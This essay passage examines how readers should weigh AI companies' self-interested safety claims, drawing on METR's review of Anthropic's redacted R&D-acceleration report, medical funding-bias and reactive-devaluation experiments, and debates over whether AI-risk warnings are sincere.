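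The self-serving explanation is that the redactions protect Anthropic's lead and may also hide evidence that would embarrass the company or weaken its case. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, leaned towards this view. After Anthropic refused to give the committee the unredacted report, Byrne (2026) wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

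The redactions alone can't show whether the hidden material is embarrassing, because a company would redact it either way. Suppose Anthropic would redact material like this with probability 0.9 if it were embarrassing and 0.8 if it were harmless. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.1, so the redactions would raise a 30 per cent suspicion that the material is embarrassing to about 33 per cent.

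Milgrom's result doesn't justify assuming the worst here either, since disclosure would have some downside for Anthropic even if the evidence were flattering. It is also unclear which evidence would be worst for the company. Rapid acceleration supports Amodei's call for a slowdown and may impress shareholders, but it also makes Anthropic look reckless for continuing. Anthropic could therefore have reasons to make its progress look either faster or slower than it is.

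An earlier document shows how an accurate statement can leave out something important. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with what METR found in the private version, where the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Milgrom's suspicious buyer might have guessed from the public wording that the figure was close to 2, since a company with a figure of 1.3 would have little reason to compare it with 2.

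#### What outside access repaired

Milgrom's result depends partly on readers knowing that information has been withheld, and METR's access met that condition. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew roughly what was missing. Without the right to disclose redactions, readers might have assumed that the published benchmark figures were the whole case.

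Those published figures can be interpreted in different ways. METR's main benchmark estimate was an acceleration of 1.9 times, but Bot Mutiny reported that other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's overall conclusion also relied on the redacted evidence, and METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The reader therefore has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

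Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had explained why this matters six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepted that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she wanted evaluators to publish enough evidence for those scientists to reach their own conclusions. That would also make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. She saw a benefit in competitors learning from the evidence too, because they need to know how other companies manage risk before they can agree on standards. That argument applies better to methods of monitoring a model than to methods of building one faster, and a company that redacts both for the same reason should have to explain why.

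METR reported no clear obstacle that would stop the acceleration from continuing, but Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's redactions included the bottleneck analysis behind this finding. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and he urged Congress to subpoena the full version.

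#### How far to trust METR

An evaluator's word also needs weighing. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and the two organisations are socially too close. Some METR employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thought that METR would probably have to step aside under the legal standards of independence for accountants. Gyges got the facts about social ties from METR, which had disclosed them against its own interest.

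METR depends on being invited back, which gives it a reason to be kind, so its praise is weaker evidence than its criticism. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. In November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR's disagreement about the threshold deserves more weight than its agreement about the risk.

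METR's staff had also not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. This makes it less likely that they found a doubling because they were looking for one.

Reviewers who are given non-public evidence may not judge whether the public should see it too. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which dealt with Anthropic's February report, METR said it had not assessed whether it was appropriate to leave the non-public evidence out. Someone other than the company should make that assessment, because a company could use "this would help our competitors" as an excuse to withhold almost anything.

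Byrne's committee has offered to receive the evidence in private. On 4 December Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland told him that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share the omitted information. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Confidential disclosure would address much of the worry about competitors, though the company could still fear a leak. It would also let people who don't depend on Anthropic for access read the evidence, although they would probably need expert advisers to understand it.

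### Questions to ask about a claim

Four questions cover most of what a reader without inside knowledge can do.

**Could anyone check the claim?** Anthropic reported a staff survey on how much its Mythos model increased productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the survey had put to employees and how long they had spent answering it. Such details would hardly help a competitor build a better model. When a company could make a claim checkable with almost no downside and doesn't, Milgrom's suspicion is much more reasonable than when the details are trade secrets. METR later found that the survey results in Anthropic's February report were weak evidence about overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

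A statement deserves little weight if the proposer would have made it anyway. Anthropic's agreement with METR that progress has sped up fits its campaign for a slowdown, so it adds little to METR's own finding. White's admission about verification also adds little. It runs against the company's interest, which would normally make it more informative, but anyone could see that the redactions made the work hard to verify, and denying it would have looked foolish. Words deserve more weight when the proposer backs them with actions that go against its own interest.

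To find out what the proposer has left out, a reader can ask for the range around an estimate, the tests that the company ran but did not report, and a description of any evidence it withheld. A reader can also ask why a statement isn't more precise. "Less than 2" could mean 1.1 or 1.97, and the difference would matter if a law took effect at 2.

**Does anyone with opposing interests agree?** Anthropic and OpenAI both want the leading companies to slow down, but both would gain from a deal that protected their positions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Confirmation from a company that would lose from the slowdown would be stronger evidence. Cotra suggested outside scientists as another source, since a catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone and they have much less to gain from faster development. An opponent's failure to refute a claim can also support it, but only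 if the opponent has seen the evidence. If Sacks has never seen Anthropic's private test results, his failure to refute them does not support them.

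## What experiments show about discounting interested sources

The legislator in the earlier example had to guess how often a company would warn of a danger that didn't exist. There is firmer evidence about interested sources in medicine, because drug companies pay for many trials of their own products and other researchers often test the same drugs.

### How far sponsorship changes results

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that were not. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, so if half of the other studies found this, about 64 per cent of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions agreed less often with their own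 results.

Standard quality checks did not explain the gap, so a reader who examined only the methods would have had no warning of it. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most checks, and better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment).

The evidence is weaker than the number of papers suggests. Lundh and colleagues rated its quality as moderate for results and low for conclusions, and the four papers they had on side effects were inconclusive. Some of the papers probably compared trials of different drugs for different diseases, a problem that *Financial conflicts of interest and estimated intervention effects* raises. Companies might get better results simply because they choose better drugs to test.

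Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials in which different sponsors had tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs against each other. Wyeth, for example, was the only funder of fourteen trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with a competitor's, Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a product looked 49 per cent more effective when its maker was involved in the trial (0.52 standard deviations instead of 0.35). A reader who saw the higher figure should have discounted it by about a third.

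All of these trials were randomised and double-blind, so their design showed little sign of the sponsor's influence. Oostrom concluded that most of the gap arose because trials in which the manufacturer's drug did well were more likely to be published. The gap shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, though other research practices changed at about the same time. An AI developer that announced its safety tests before running them would give readers similar protection, and its results would deserve a smaller discount.

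What the funder controls also matters. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials and found no significant overall link between commercial funding and the size of a treatment's effect. But trials exaggerated the effect by 12 per cent on average where the funder was likely to have influenced their design, conduct, analysis or reporting. Nejstgaard and colleagues acknowledged that the difference between the two groups of studies needs confirmation. If it is confirmed, a reader of METR's work on Anthropic should worry more about Anthropic's power to redact the report than about the free use of Claude.

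Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, argued that nobody had identified a clear mechanism for funding bias and that industry influence should not count as a distinct form of bias. Oostrom did identify a mechanism, at least for psychiatric drugs, but it is ordinary publication bias, so Roig-Loscertales may be right on the second point.

Favourable results from sponsored trials can be so common that they carry little information. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92 per cent of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, against 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Highly cited trials are not typical, however, and companies may have good reason to expect success before they pay for a large trial.

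### Physicians and the invented drugs

If a source's interest distorts its evidence, readers should discount that evidence. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, tested how physicians do this. The researchers wrote 27 summaries of trials of three invented drugs, one for each combination of drug, rigour (high, medium or low) and funding disclosure. Each summary named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the US government's medical research agency), or gave no funder. The researchers invited 503 specialists in internal medicine, and 269 took part. Each physician read three summaries, one at each level of rigour and one with each kind of funding disclosure.

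The physicians recognised good methods and were most willing to prescribe the drugs tested in rigorous trials, but they also marked down trials funded by industry. Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones* quotes the results as odds ratios. Compared with naming no funder, naming a drug company multiplied the odds that a physician would see the trial as highly rigorous by 0.63, the odds of confidence in its results by 0.71, and the odds of willingness to prescribe the drug by 0.68. If half the physicians would have prescribed a drug with no funder named, about 40 per cent would have done so if a company was named. The gap between industry and NIH trials was wider than the gap between industry trials and those with no funder named.

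Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the discount was about the same for strong and weak trials. He and his colleagues thought this was a mistake. They believed that a trial's rigour should be the main reason to trust it, and that suspicion of the funder makes more sense when a trial is badly controlled, because there is more room for bias. They worried that excessive scepticism would keep good results from reaching patients. BioCentury's *NEJM editor* (2012) reported that Jeffrey Drazen, who edited the journal that published the study, agreed in an editorial that physicians should judge trials by their design, not their sponsorship.

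*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on NEJM's own blog, defended the physicians. It pointed out that a company may leave a failed trial unpublished, test its drug against a weak competitor, or promote a secondary measure because the drug did better on it, and that a summary of a large, randomised, blind trial wouldn't show these choices. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* took a middle position. It argued that a discount is rational if such problems are more common in industry research, but that a list of scandals doesn't show that they are, and that nobody knew how large the discount should be.

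Oostrom's later finding about publication supports the defenders, since even a rigorous published trial cannot reveal the unpublished ones. But Kesselheim and colleagues were right that a weak trial leaves room for further distortion, so readers should usually discount it more than a strong one. With only 269 physicians, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in how much they discounted weak and strong trials.

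The experiment had other limits. The summaries that named a drug company also disclosed that the lead author had a financial tie to it, so the physicians may have been reacting to that tie rather than to the source of funding. The physicians also knew that the drugs were imaginary, and no patient depended on their answers.

Two later experiments did not find the same discount. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave each of 354 French general practitioners a summary of one of 75 real industry-funded trials. Naming the funder raised average confidence in the conclusions by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Also disclosing the authors' financial ties left confidence 0.4 points lower than with no disclosure. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the experiment was only large enough to detect a big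 effect.

In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists about a trial of an invented antipsychotic drug. Disclosing industry funding made almost no difference to the trial's credibility, which averaged 4.64 out of 10 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it. The psychiatrists found the trial more credible when the new drug did no better than an existing one (5.10) than when it did better (4.29). Yet their average agreement that a drug company can influence a study's results was 8.0 out of 10.

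The findings may differ because each American physician saw all three kinds of funding statement and could compare them, while the French and Dutch doctors each saw only one summary. If so, how much readers discount a study depends partly on whether something draws their attention to its funder. In the AI debate, critics constantly draw attention to the proposer's interests, so readers probably resemble the American physicians. They may apply one discount to everything Anthropic says, including claims they could check for themselves.

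### Offers from the other side

Psychologists have found a stronger reaction when a proposal comes from an opponent. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger called it reactive devaluation: people value an offer less because of who makes it. In an early experiment, Stillinger and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. According to Surf Wiki's *Reactive devaluation*, 90 per cent thought the plan was even-handed or good for the United States when the researchers attributed it to President Reagan, compared with 80 per cent when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44 per cent when they attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

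The analysts had no obvious side, so their figure is the best measure here of how people judged the plan itself. The figure was 10 points higher when the plan was presented as Reagan's and 36 points lower when it was presented as Gorbachev's. Some of that drop was reasonable, because the pedestrians had no treaty to read and a Soviet leader was unlikely to offer a plan that was bad for his own country. But a plan that is good for one side can also be good for the other, and the experiment can't show how much of the drop was excessive.

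In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002), Ifat Maoz, Lee Ross and two colleagues gave people real peace plans to read. Israeli Jews rated a plan written by Israel's own government lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In a second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side. These results are more informative than Stillinger's because of the false labels. Suspicion of a Palestinian author could not have helped the first group understand an Israeli plan.

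Political outlook mattered too. Arabs and hawkish Jews thought a proposal from a dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while dovish Jews did not. A third study examined whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who wrote them. This could easily happen with a law such as Anthropic's draft bill, which would let a court block a model that poses an "imminent" risk. A reader who trusts the company might think "imminent" includes next month, while one who doesn't might think it means the next hour.

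An opponent's reaction to a proposal can affect how people judge it, much as the opponent's authorship does. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews viewed an Israeli concession more favorably when they read that the Palestinians had rejected it than when they read that the Palestinians had accepted it. Assouline and Trager (2015), in *Topology of a Gordian Knot*, surveyed a representative sample of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. Approval of the same settlement depended strongly on whether the researchers described it as a negotiating defeat for the Israelis.

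These studies support the basic finding in more than one setting, but several come from the same circle of researchers and most concern a single conflict. People negotiating with an enemy also have more to fear from a trap than people reading an AI bill, so the effect may well be smaller when the opponent is a software company.

### Judging people who gain from doing good

People can think worse of a good deed done for gain than of no good deed at all, which is a further difficulty for a company that profits from a safety rule. George Newman and Daylian Cain called this effect *Tainted Altruism* (2014). In one of their four experiments, people read about a man who tried to win a woman's affection by working where she worked, either as a volunteer at a homeless shelter or as an employee at a coffee shop. They judged him more harshly in the shelter version, although his motive was the same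 and only the shelter work helped people in need.

Newman and Cain proposed that people compare the volunteer with someone who helps for unselfish reasons, but don't think to compare the man in the coffee shop with anyone. The researchers weakened the effect by changing the comparison. People who read that the clothing company Gap kept half the profits from a charity product line thought badly of the campaign, but thought better of it when reminded that Gap didn't have to give anything. Choosing a baseline makes the same correction. Anthropic looks worse beside an imaginary company that campaigns for safety at a loss than beside a real one that sells similar models and opposes every rule.

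Tamar Makov and Newman (2016) found a related reaction to companies that profit from environmental measures. People sometimes rated these measures lower than profit-seeking with no environmental benefit. This extends the earlier result to corporate policy, but it is not independent confirmation because Newman worked on both papers.

People also overestimate how much self-interest drives others. In *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest* (1998), Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner asked students whether they would give blood for $15 or for nothing, and how many of their fellow students would. The students expected the payment to nearly double the share of donors, from 33 to 62 per cent, but 63 per cent said they would give blood for nothing and 73 per cent for the money. They had mainly underestimated how many would donate unpaid. In other studies in the paper, people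 overestimated how much belonging to an affected group, such as smokers, shapes opinions about policy.

This is the best-replicated finding about motives. Cameron Brick, Gilad Feldman and colleagues (2021) reported two successful preregistered replications. But the subjects were individuals with little at stake. A company has shareholders and managers whose pay depends on profit, so self-interest may predict its conduct better than it predicts a student's.

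*Motive Attribution Asymmetry for Love vs. Hate Drives Intractable Conflict* (2014), by Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges, reports five studies of how people explain an opponent's aggression. The participants were 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. People tended to say that their own side fought out of love for its members and that the other side fought out of hatred. In the last study, this bias shrank when the researchers offered Democrats and Republicans money for judging the other party accurately. Some of the bias therefore came from not trying to be accurate, which suggests that people could correct it.

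The study measured love and hate, so it isn't direct evidence about greed. But the AI dispute shows a similar pattern, with each side describing its own position as concern for the public and the other's as a bid for money or power. Sacks and Anthropic could still be right about each other, since people who overestimate self-interest on average will sometimes be judging a company that is selfish. But the experiments show that a strong feeling that an opponent has bad motives is poor evidence that they do.

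### Evidence in comments on AI rules

The physicians and pedestrians were reacting to labels that researchers had given them. In policymaking, interested parties decide what evidence to supply. When an American federal agency plans a rule, it usually has to invite written comments from the public and consider them. Some fear that companies use this process to overwhelm regulators with technical material that only the companies can afford to produce, which scholars call information capture.

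In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal dockets about AI (the public files for proposed rules or requests for information). They left out comments shorter than two pages and near-identical letters from mass campaigns. They used a language model to extract every source the commenters cited, and checked its accuracy against more than 100 documents they had labelled by hand.

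At equal length, comments from businesses cited fewer sources than those from any other group except individuals. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The difference was greatest for research articles, which universities cited at roughly eight times the business rate. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry overwhelm regulators with information, though they noted that companies can also exert influence in other ways, such as lobbying.

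Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, complicate this result because they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies describing their experience and associations citing the law. Counting only the companies' own comments therefore misses part of what industry sends to regulators.

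About half of the comments from businesses cited the company's own work at least once, a share that did not differ reliably from that of other groups. Most self-citation came from a few organisations, with 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, producing 55 per cent of it. Tran and colleagues write that business commenters refer to their own research most often, but among the research articles each group cited, 40 per cent of those cited by universities were their own work, against 16 per cent for businesses. Of the articles that businesses cited from their own work, 64 per cent had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38 per cent for universities. Tran and colleagues treat this difference as a lead for further study.

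A count of citations does not measure how good the evidence is. Most of the sources that businesses cited were websites, which could hold anything from a technical report to an advertisement. A company that described its own test results without citing a document would seem to have supplied no evidence. The figures also don't show how a comment affected a regulator. Tran and colleagues go further than their data when they call industry's demand for "evidence-based policymaking" a potential delaying tactic. A company might cite little because it wants delay, or because its lawyers wrote the comment quickly.

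The study gives people judging a proposal a reason to check what evidence each commenter has supplied before discounting a comment because of the commenter's interests. For example, a company's comment with three solid sources deserves more attention than a charity's comment with thirty links to its own blog.

### Removing the proposer's name

Readers can go wrong by ignoring a source's interest or by reacting too strongly to its name. They can correct for both errors by judging the proposal first without its author's name, then restoring the name and justifying any change in their judgment.

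Someone other than the reader should prepare a copy of the text that leaves out the proposer's name, its slogans and any praise from its allies, but keeps the duties, thresholds and penalties. The reader then writes down a judgement of each part, with reasons, before learning who wrote it. Without a written record, the reader could easily misremember having had doubts all along.

When the proposer's name is restored, changing a score is justified only where the name adds information that the text did not. The scores below are an invented example in which a congressional aide rates parts of Anthropic's case out of 10.

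| Part of Anthropic's case | Score without the name | Score with the name | Does the name justify the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators must report an imminent risk within 72 hours | 7 | 5 | No. The duty would be the same if anyone else had proposed it. |
| The thresholds for casualties and damage match California's | 6 | 4 | No. The aide can compare the two texts. |
| Each developer chooses and pays its own evaluator | 4 | 3 | Mostly not. Every developer would have this choice, so the first score should already allow for careless ones. |
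| Biological risks may soon follow cyber risks | 6 | 4 | Yes, in part. Much of the evidence comes from the company's own tests. |

The aide should restore the points lost on the first two rows. On the last row, the size of the discount depends on how much of the evidence outsiders have seen and who decided what to publish. The aide should not lower any score again for Anthropic's private benefit, because the aide already counted it when working out who gains from the rule.

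A name can also raise a score, as Reagan's did. An aide who admires Amodei and gives his forecast two extra points has to justify them in the same way. The critics' arguments should go through the same review. Without Sacks's name, his complaint about queues is a prediction about how long an agency would take to approve a model, which the aide can compare with other agencies' track records.

In practice, people who follow AI policy will often guess the author. The aide can then ask whether the verdict would be the same if Sacks had proposed the bill and Anthropic had attacked it. Some evidence suggests that this kind of exercise helps. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies on whether it deters murder. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased did little to stop them favouring the studies that supported their views.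 They were less biased when told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study's methods the same way if its results had pointed in the opposite direction.

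## Judging sincerity from conduct

The seventh step, after restoring the proposer's name, is to judge its sincerity. This is necessary only for the few parts of its case that depend on whether it means what it says, such as forecasts based on private tests and choices that the rule leaves to the company. Even there, sincerity removes only one source of error, since an honest forecaster can be wrong and a well-meaning company can hire an incompetent evaluator.

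### Five tests

Outsiders can't observe a proposer's beliefs, so they have to judge sincerity from public conduct. Conduct is good evidence of sincerity if a sincere proposer would be much more likely to behave that way than an insincere one (the likelihood ratio discussed earlier). Five kinds of conduct are worth checking, though none is conclusive.

| Conduct | How an insincere proposer could pass | Why a sincere one might fail |
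|---|---|---|
| It held the same view before there was money in it | It repeats an old view that it no longer believes | It learned of the danger through its work |
| It takes the same position in private lobbying as in public | It expects a leak | It settles for what legislators will pass |
| It accepts costs for its position | It expects the rule to repay them | Its investors would replace managers who gave up too much |
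| It applies the rule to itself first | It already complies | Competitors that carried on would overtake it |
| It keeps its support after an amendment removes its private benefit | It gains in some other way | The amendment also made the rule worse |

A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere proposer would refuse to make it. Economists call such an act a costly signal. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign site, complains that Anthropic gave $20 million to a political action committee that backs AI restrictions. At the revenue rate Bloomberg reported in August 2026, Anthropic takes in that much in under three hours. The donation is not evidence of sincerity by this test, because a company that expected to profit from the restrictions would gladly make it.

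Anthropic did rather badly on private lobbying, since its confidential draft bill left out safeguards that it had publicly recommended in June 2026. But if Anthropic had planned to burden its competitors with regulation, it would have wanted the private version to be stricter than the public one. The weaker draft is consistent with a company that wanted light rules for itself or, if Amodei's account is right, a policy team that went beyond its task.

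It is a lot to ask the proposer of a slowdown to slow down first. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, written after Amodei's September essay, Legum (2026) called Amodei's solutions "relatively toothless" and found no substantive indication that Anthropic was reining in its own development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, offers an innocent explanation. It says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the American government to help develop ways for everyone to slow down together. A sincere company might well decline to slow down alone for that reason, but a company that never intended to slow down would act the same way.

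The amendment test is the clearest in principle. Northgate, the invented company that campaigned for a $20 million outside test, would face this choice if legislators offered to pay its smaller competitors' fees from a levy on the largest developers. Every model would still undergo the outside test, so the public would be as safe as under the original proposal, but the fee could no longer drive anyone out of the market. If Northgate kept campaigning, it would be hard to argue that it only wanted to hurt competitors.

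Legislators seldom change only one provision of a bill at a time. They raised SB 53's revenue threshold, which spared some of Anthropic's possible competitors, but they also dropped audits that would have burdened Anthropic itself. Anthropic's support for the bill therefore can't show how it would have reacted to the higher threshold alone.

### Alexander's argument that there is no plot

In October 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the companies' sincerity in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He described three suspicions about their warnings: that they advertise how powerful the products are, distract from present harms such as plagiarism, and prepare the way for regulatory capture. He called all three "clearly false" because experts outside the big companies are just as concerned, the leaders were giving the same warnings before they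 had companies, and the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

#### Experts outside the companies

His main evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, whom he describes as mostly academics. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Katja Grace has led the survey four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so readers can compare his figures with earlier ones.

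The claims about researchers' views hold up fairly well. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and worded the extinction question in three ways. Depending on the wording, 47, 51 or 41 per cent gave extinction a probability of at least 10 per cent. On a broader question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, 38 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. About 70 per cent wanted safety research to have more priority. "Over half" is therefore at the top of the range for the extinction question, and a different wording might have produced a figure below half.

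The typical researcher in 2023 was also less pessimistic than "over half" might suggest. The median probability of extinction or something similar was 5 or 10 per cent, and 68 per cent of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. A survey can exaggerate worry if worried people are more likely to answer it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an extreme case of self-selection. Its Harvard audience gave an average answer of 50.5 per cent to a similar question, compared with 16.2 per cent for the researchers. Grace and her colleagues checked for this bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates.

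In another survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their biggest worry, and only 3 per cent prioritised existential risk. The two results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry more about misinformation, which 86 per cent of the 2023 respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. But the 3 per cent figure is evidence against the view that extinction is most researchers' main worry.

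The phrase "just as concerned" also requires a comparison between insiders and outsiders, which the survey totals don't provide. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides a small one, based on interviews in 2025 with 25 researchers, including seven at frontier companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. The sample was not random, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part.

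Outside experts have also expected slower progress than company leaders. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most expert forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. So far, events have been closer to the leaders' expectations. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. AI helped to prove one, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

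Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio both began campaigning about the danger of AI in 2023. LeCun is not worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023, so he is better described as an insider who left.

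Many experts with no AI company to promote take the danger seriously, which makes it easier to believe that an executive does too. But an executive could still use other people's sincere fear without sharing it, much as Yandle's bootleggers relied on Baptists who really did disapprove of drink.

#### Warnings that came before the companies

The evidence about Amodei himself is stronger. Alexander links to a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Amodei, who then had no job in technology, discussed the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped to make them cooperate. He also hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Greg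 Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

It is very unlikely that anyone prepared a cover story in 2013 for a company he would found in 2021. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the leading companies to slow down together also resembles what he wanted in 2017, although he was already earning his living from AI by then. We can't tell from the old debate whether he exaggerates now. People who expected early on that AI would be enormously powerful had reason to fear it and to invest in it, so it isn't surprising that some did both.

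Alexander also cites several people who left AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. He probably gave up millions as well. A cynic is unlikely to have given up so much, so these resignations are good evidence that the people who resigned were sincere. They could count for or against the colleagues who stayed, since Coxon left partly because he believed the industry was behaving recklessly.

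According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), Coxon also said that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were more worried in private than their cautious public statements suggested, and Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, backed his account of what they believe. If the warnings were advertising, the researchers would presumably be calmer in private than in public.

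Field and colleagues' anonymous interviews match Coxon's account. One researcher at a frontier company told them that its leaders raised these worries on their own initiative. The interviewer later noted in the newsletter The Attack Surface that more than 1,200 employees had since signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement and that both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it. In 2025, researchers anonymously described much the same fears that their employers acknowledged publicly a year later. We can't tell from either source what the chief executives tell their investors.

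#### Whether the plot would be a poor one

A scheme's stupidity is a weaker reason to doubt that it exists, because companies often pursue stupid schemes. Alexander's point still has some merit, because frightening warnings can put off customers and encourage officials to act. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Hedley's story about Brockman also supports Alexander, because the executive keenest on winning might have noticed if a coalition had been an obvious way to make money. But OpenAI had little to protect in 2017, while a company with a large lead in 2026 could gain a lot from an agreement that preserved the companies' current ranking.

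Warnings can work as advertising without anyone planning it, because some customers will conclude that a dangerous model must be a capable one. Warnings have also become more popular. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026 in which 55 to 77 per cent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Amodei gained very little by saying so in 2013, so the early warnings are better evidence of sincerity than the recent ones.

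Alexander makes it very hard to believe that Amodei invented the danger. He does less to rule out that executives who honestly fear AI have noticed that the fear can be useful.

### Sincere people and bad rules

The day after Alexander's post, Politico published Anthropic's draft bill, and some of the harshest criticism came from people who shared the company's fears. Even if Alexander's argument is entirely right, it doesn't help anyone decide whether a court or an agency should be able to block a model. Amodei could be entirely sincere about the danger without having read the bill, and he later admitted that he hadn't read it.

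Supporters of regulation can be sincere but careless. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a comment on *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that people who want regulation to prevent an AI catastrophe had not thought very much about how regulatory capture might make one more likely. People who share the worry can also disagree about the remedy. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about the future, 35 per cent chose a slower pace and 39 per cent a faster one. Opinion may have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but they could still disagree about any particular bill.

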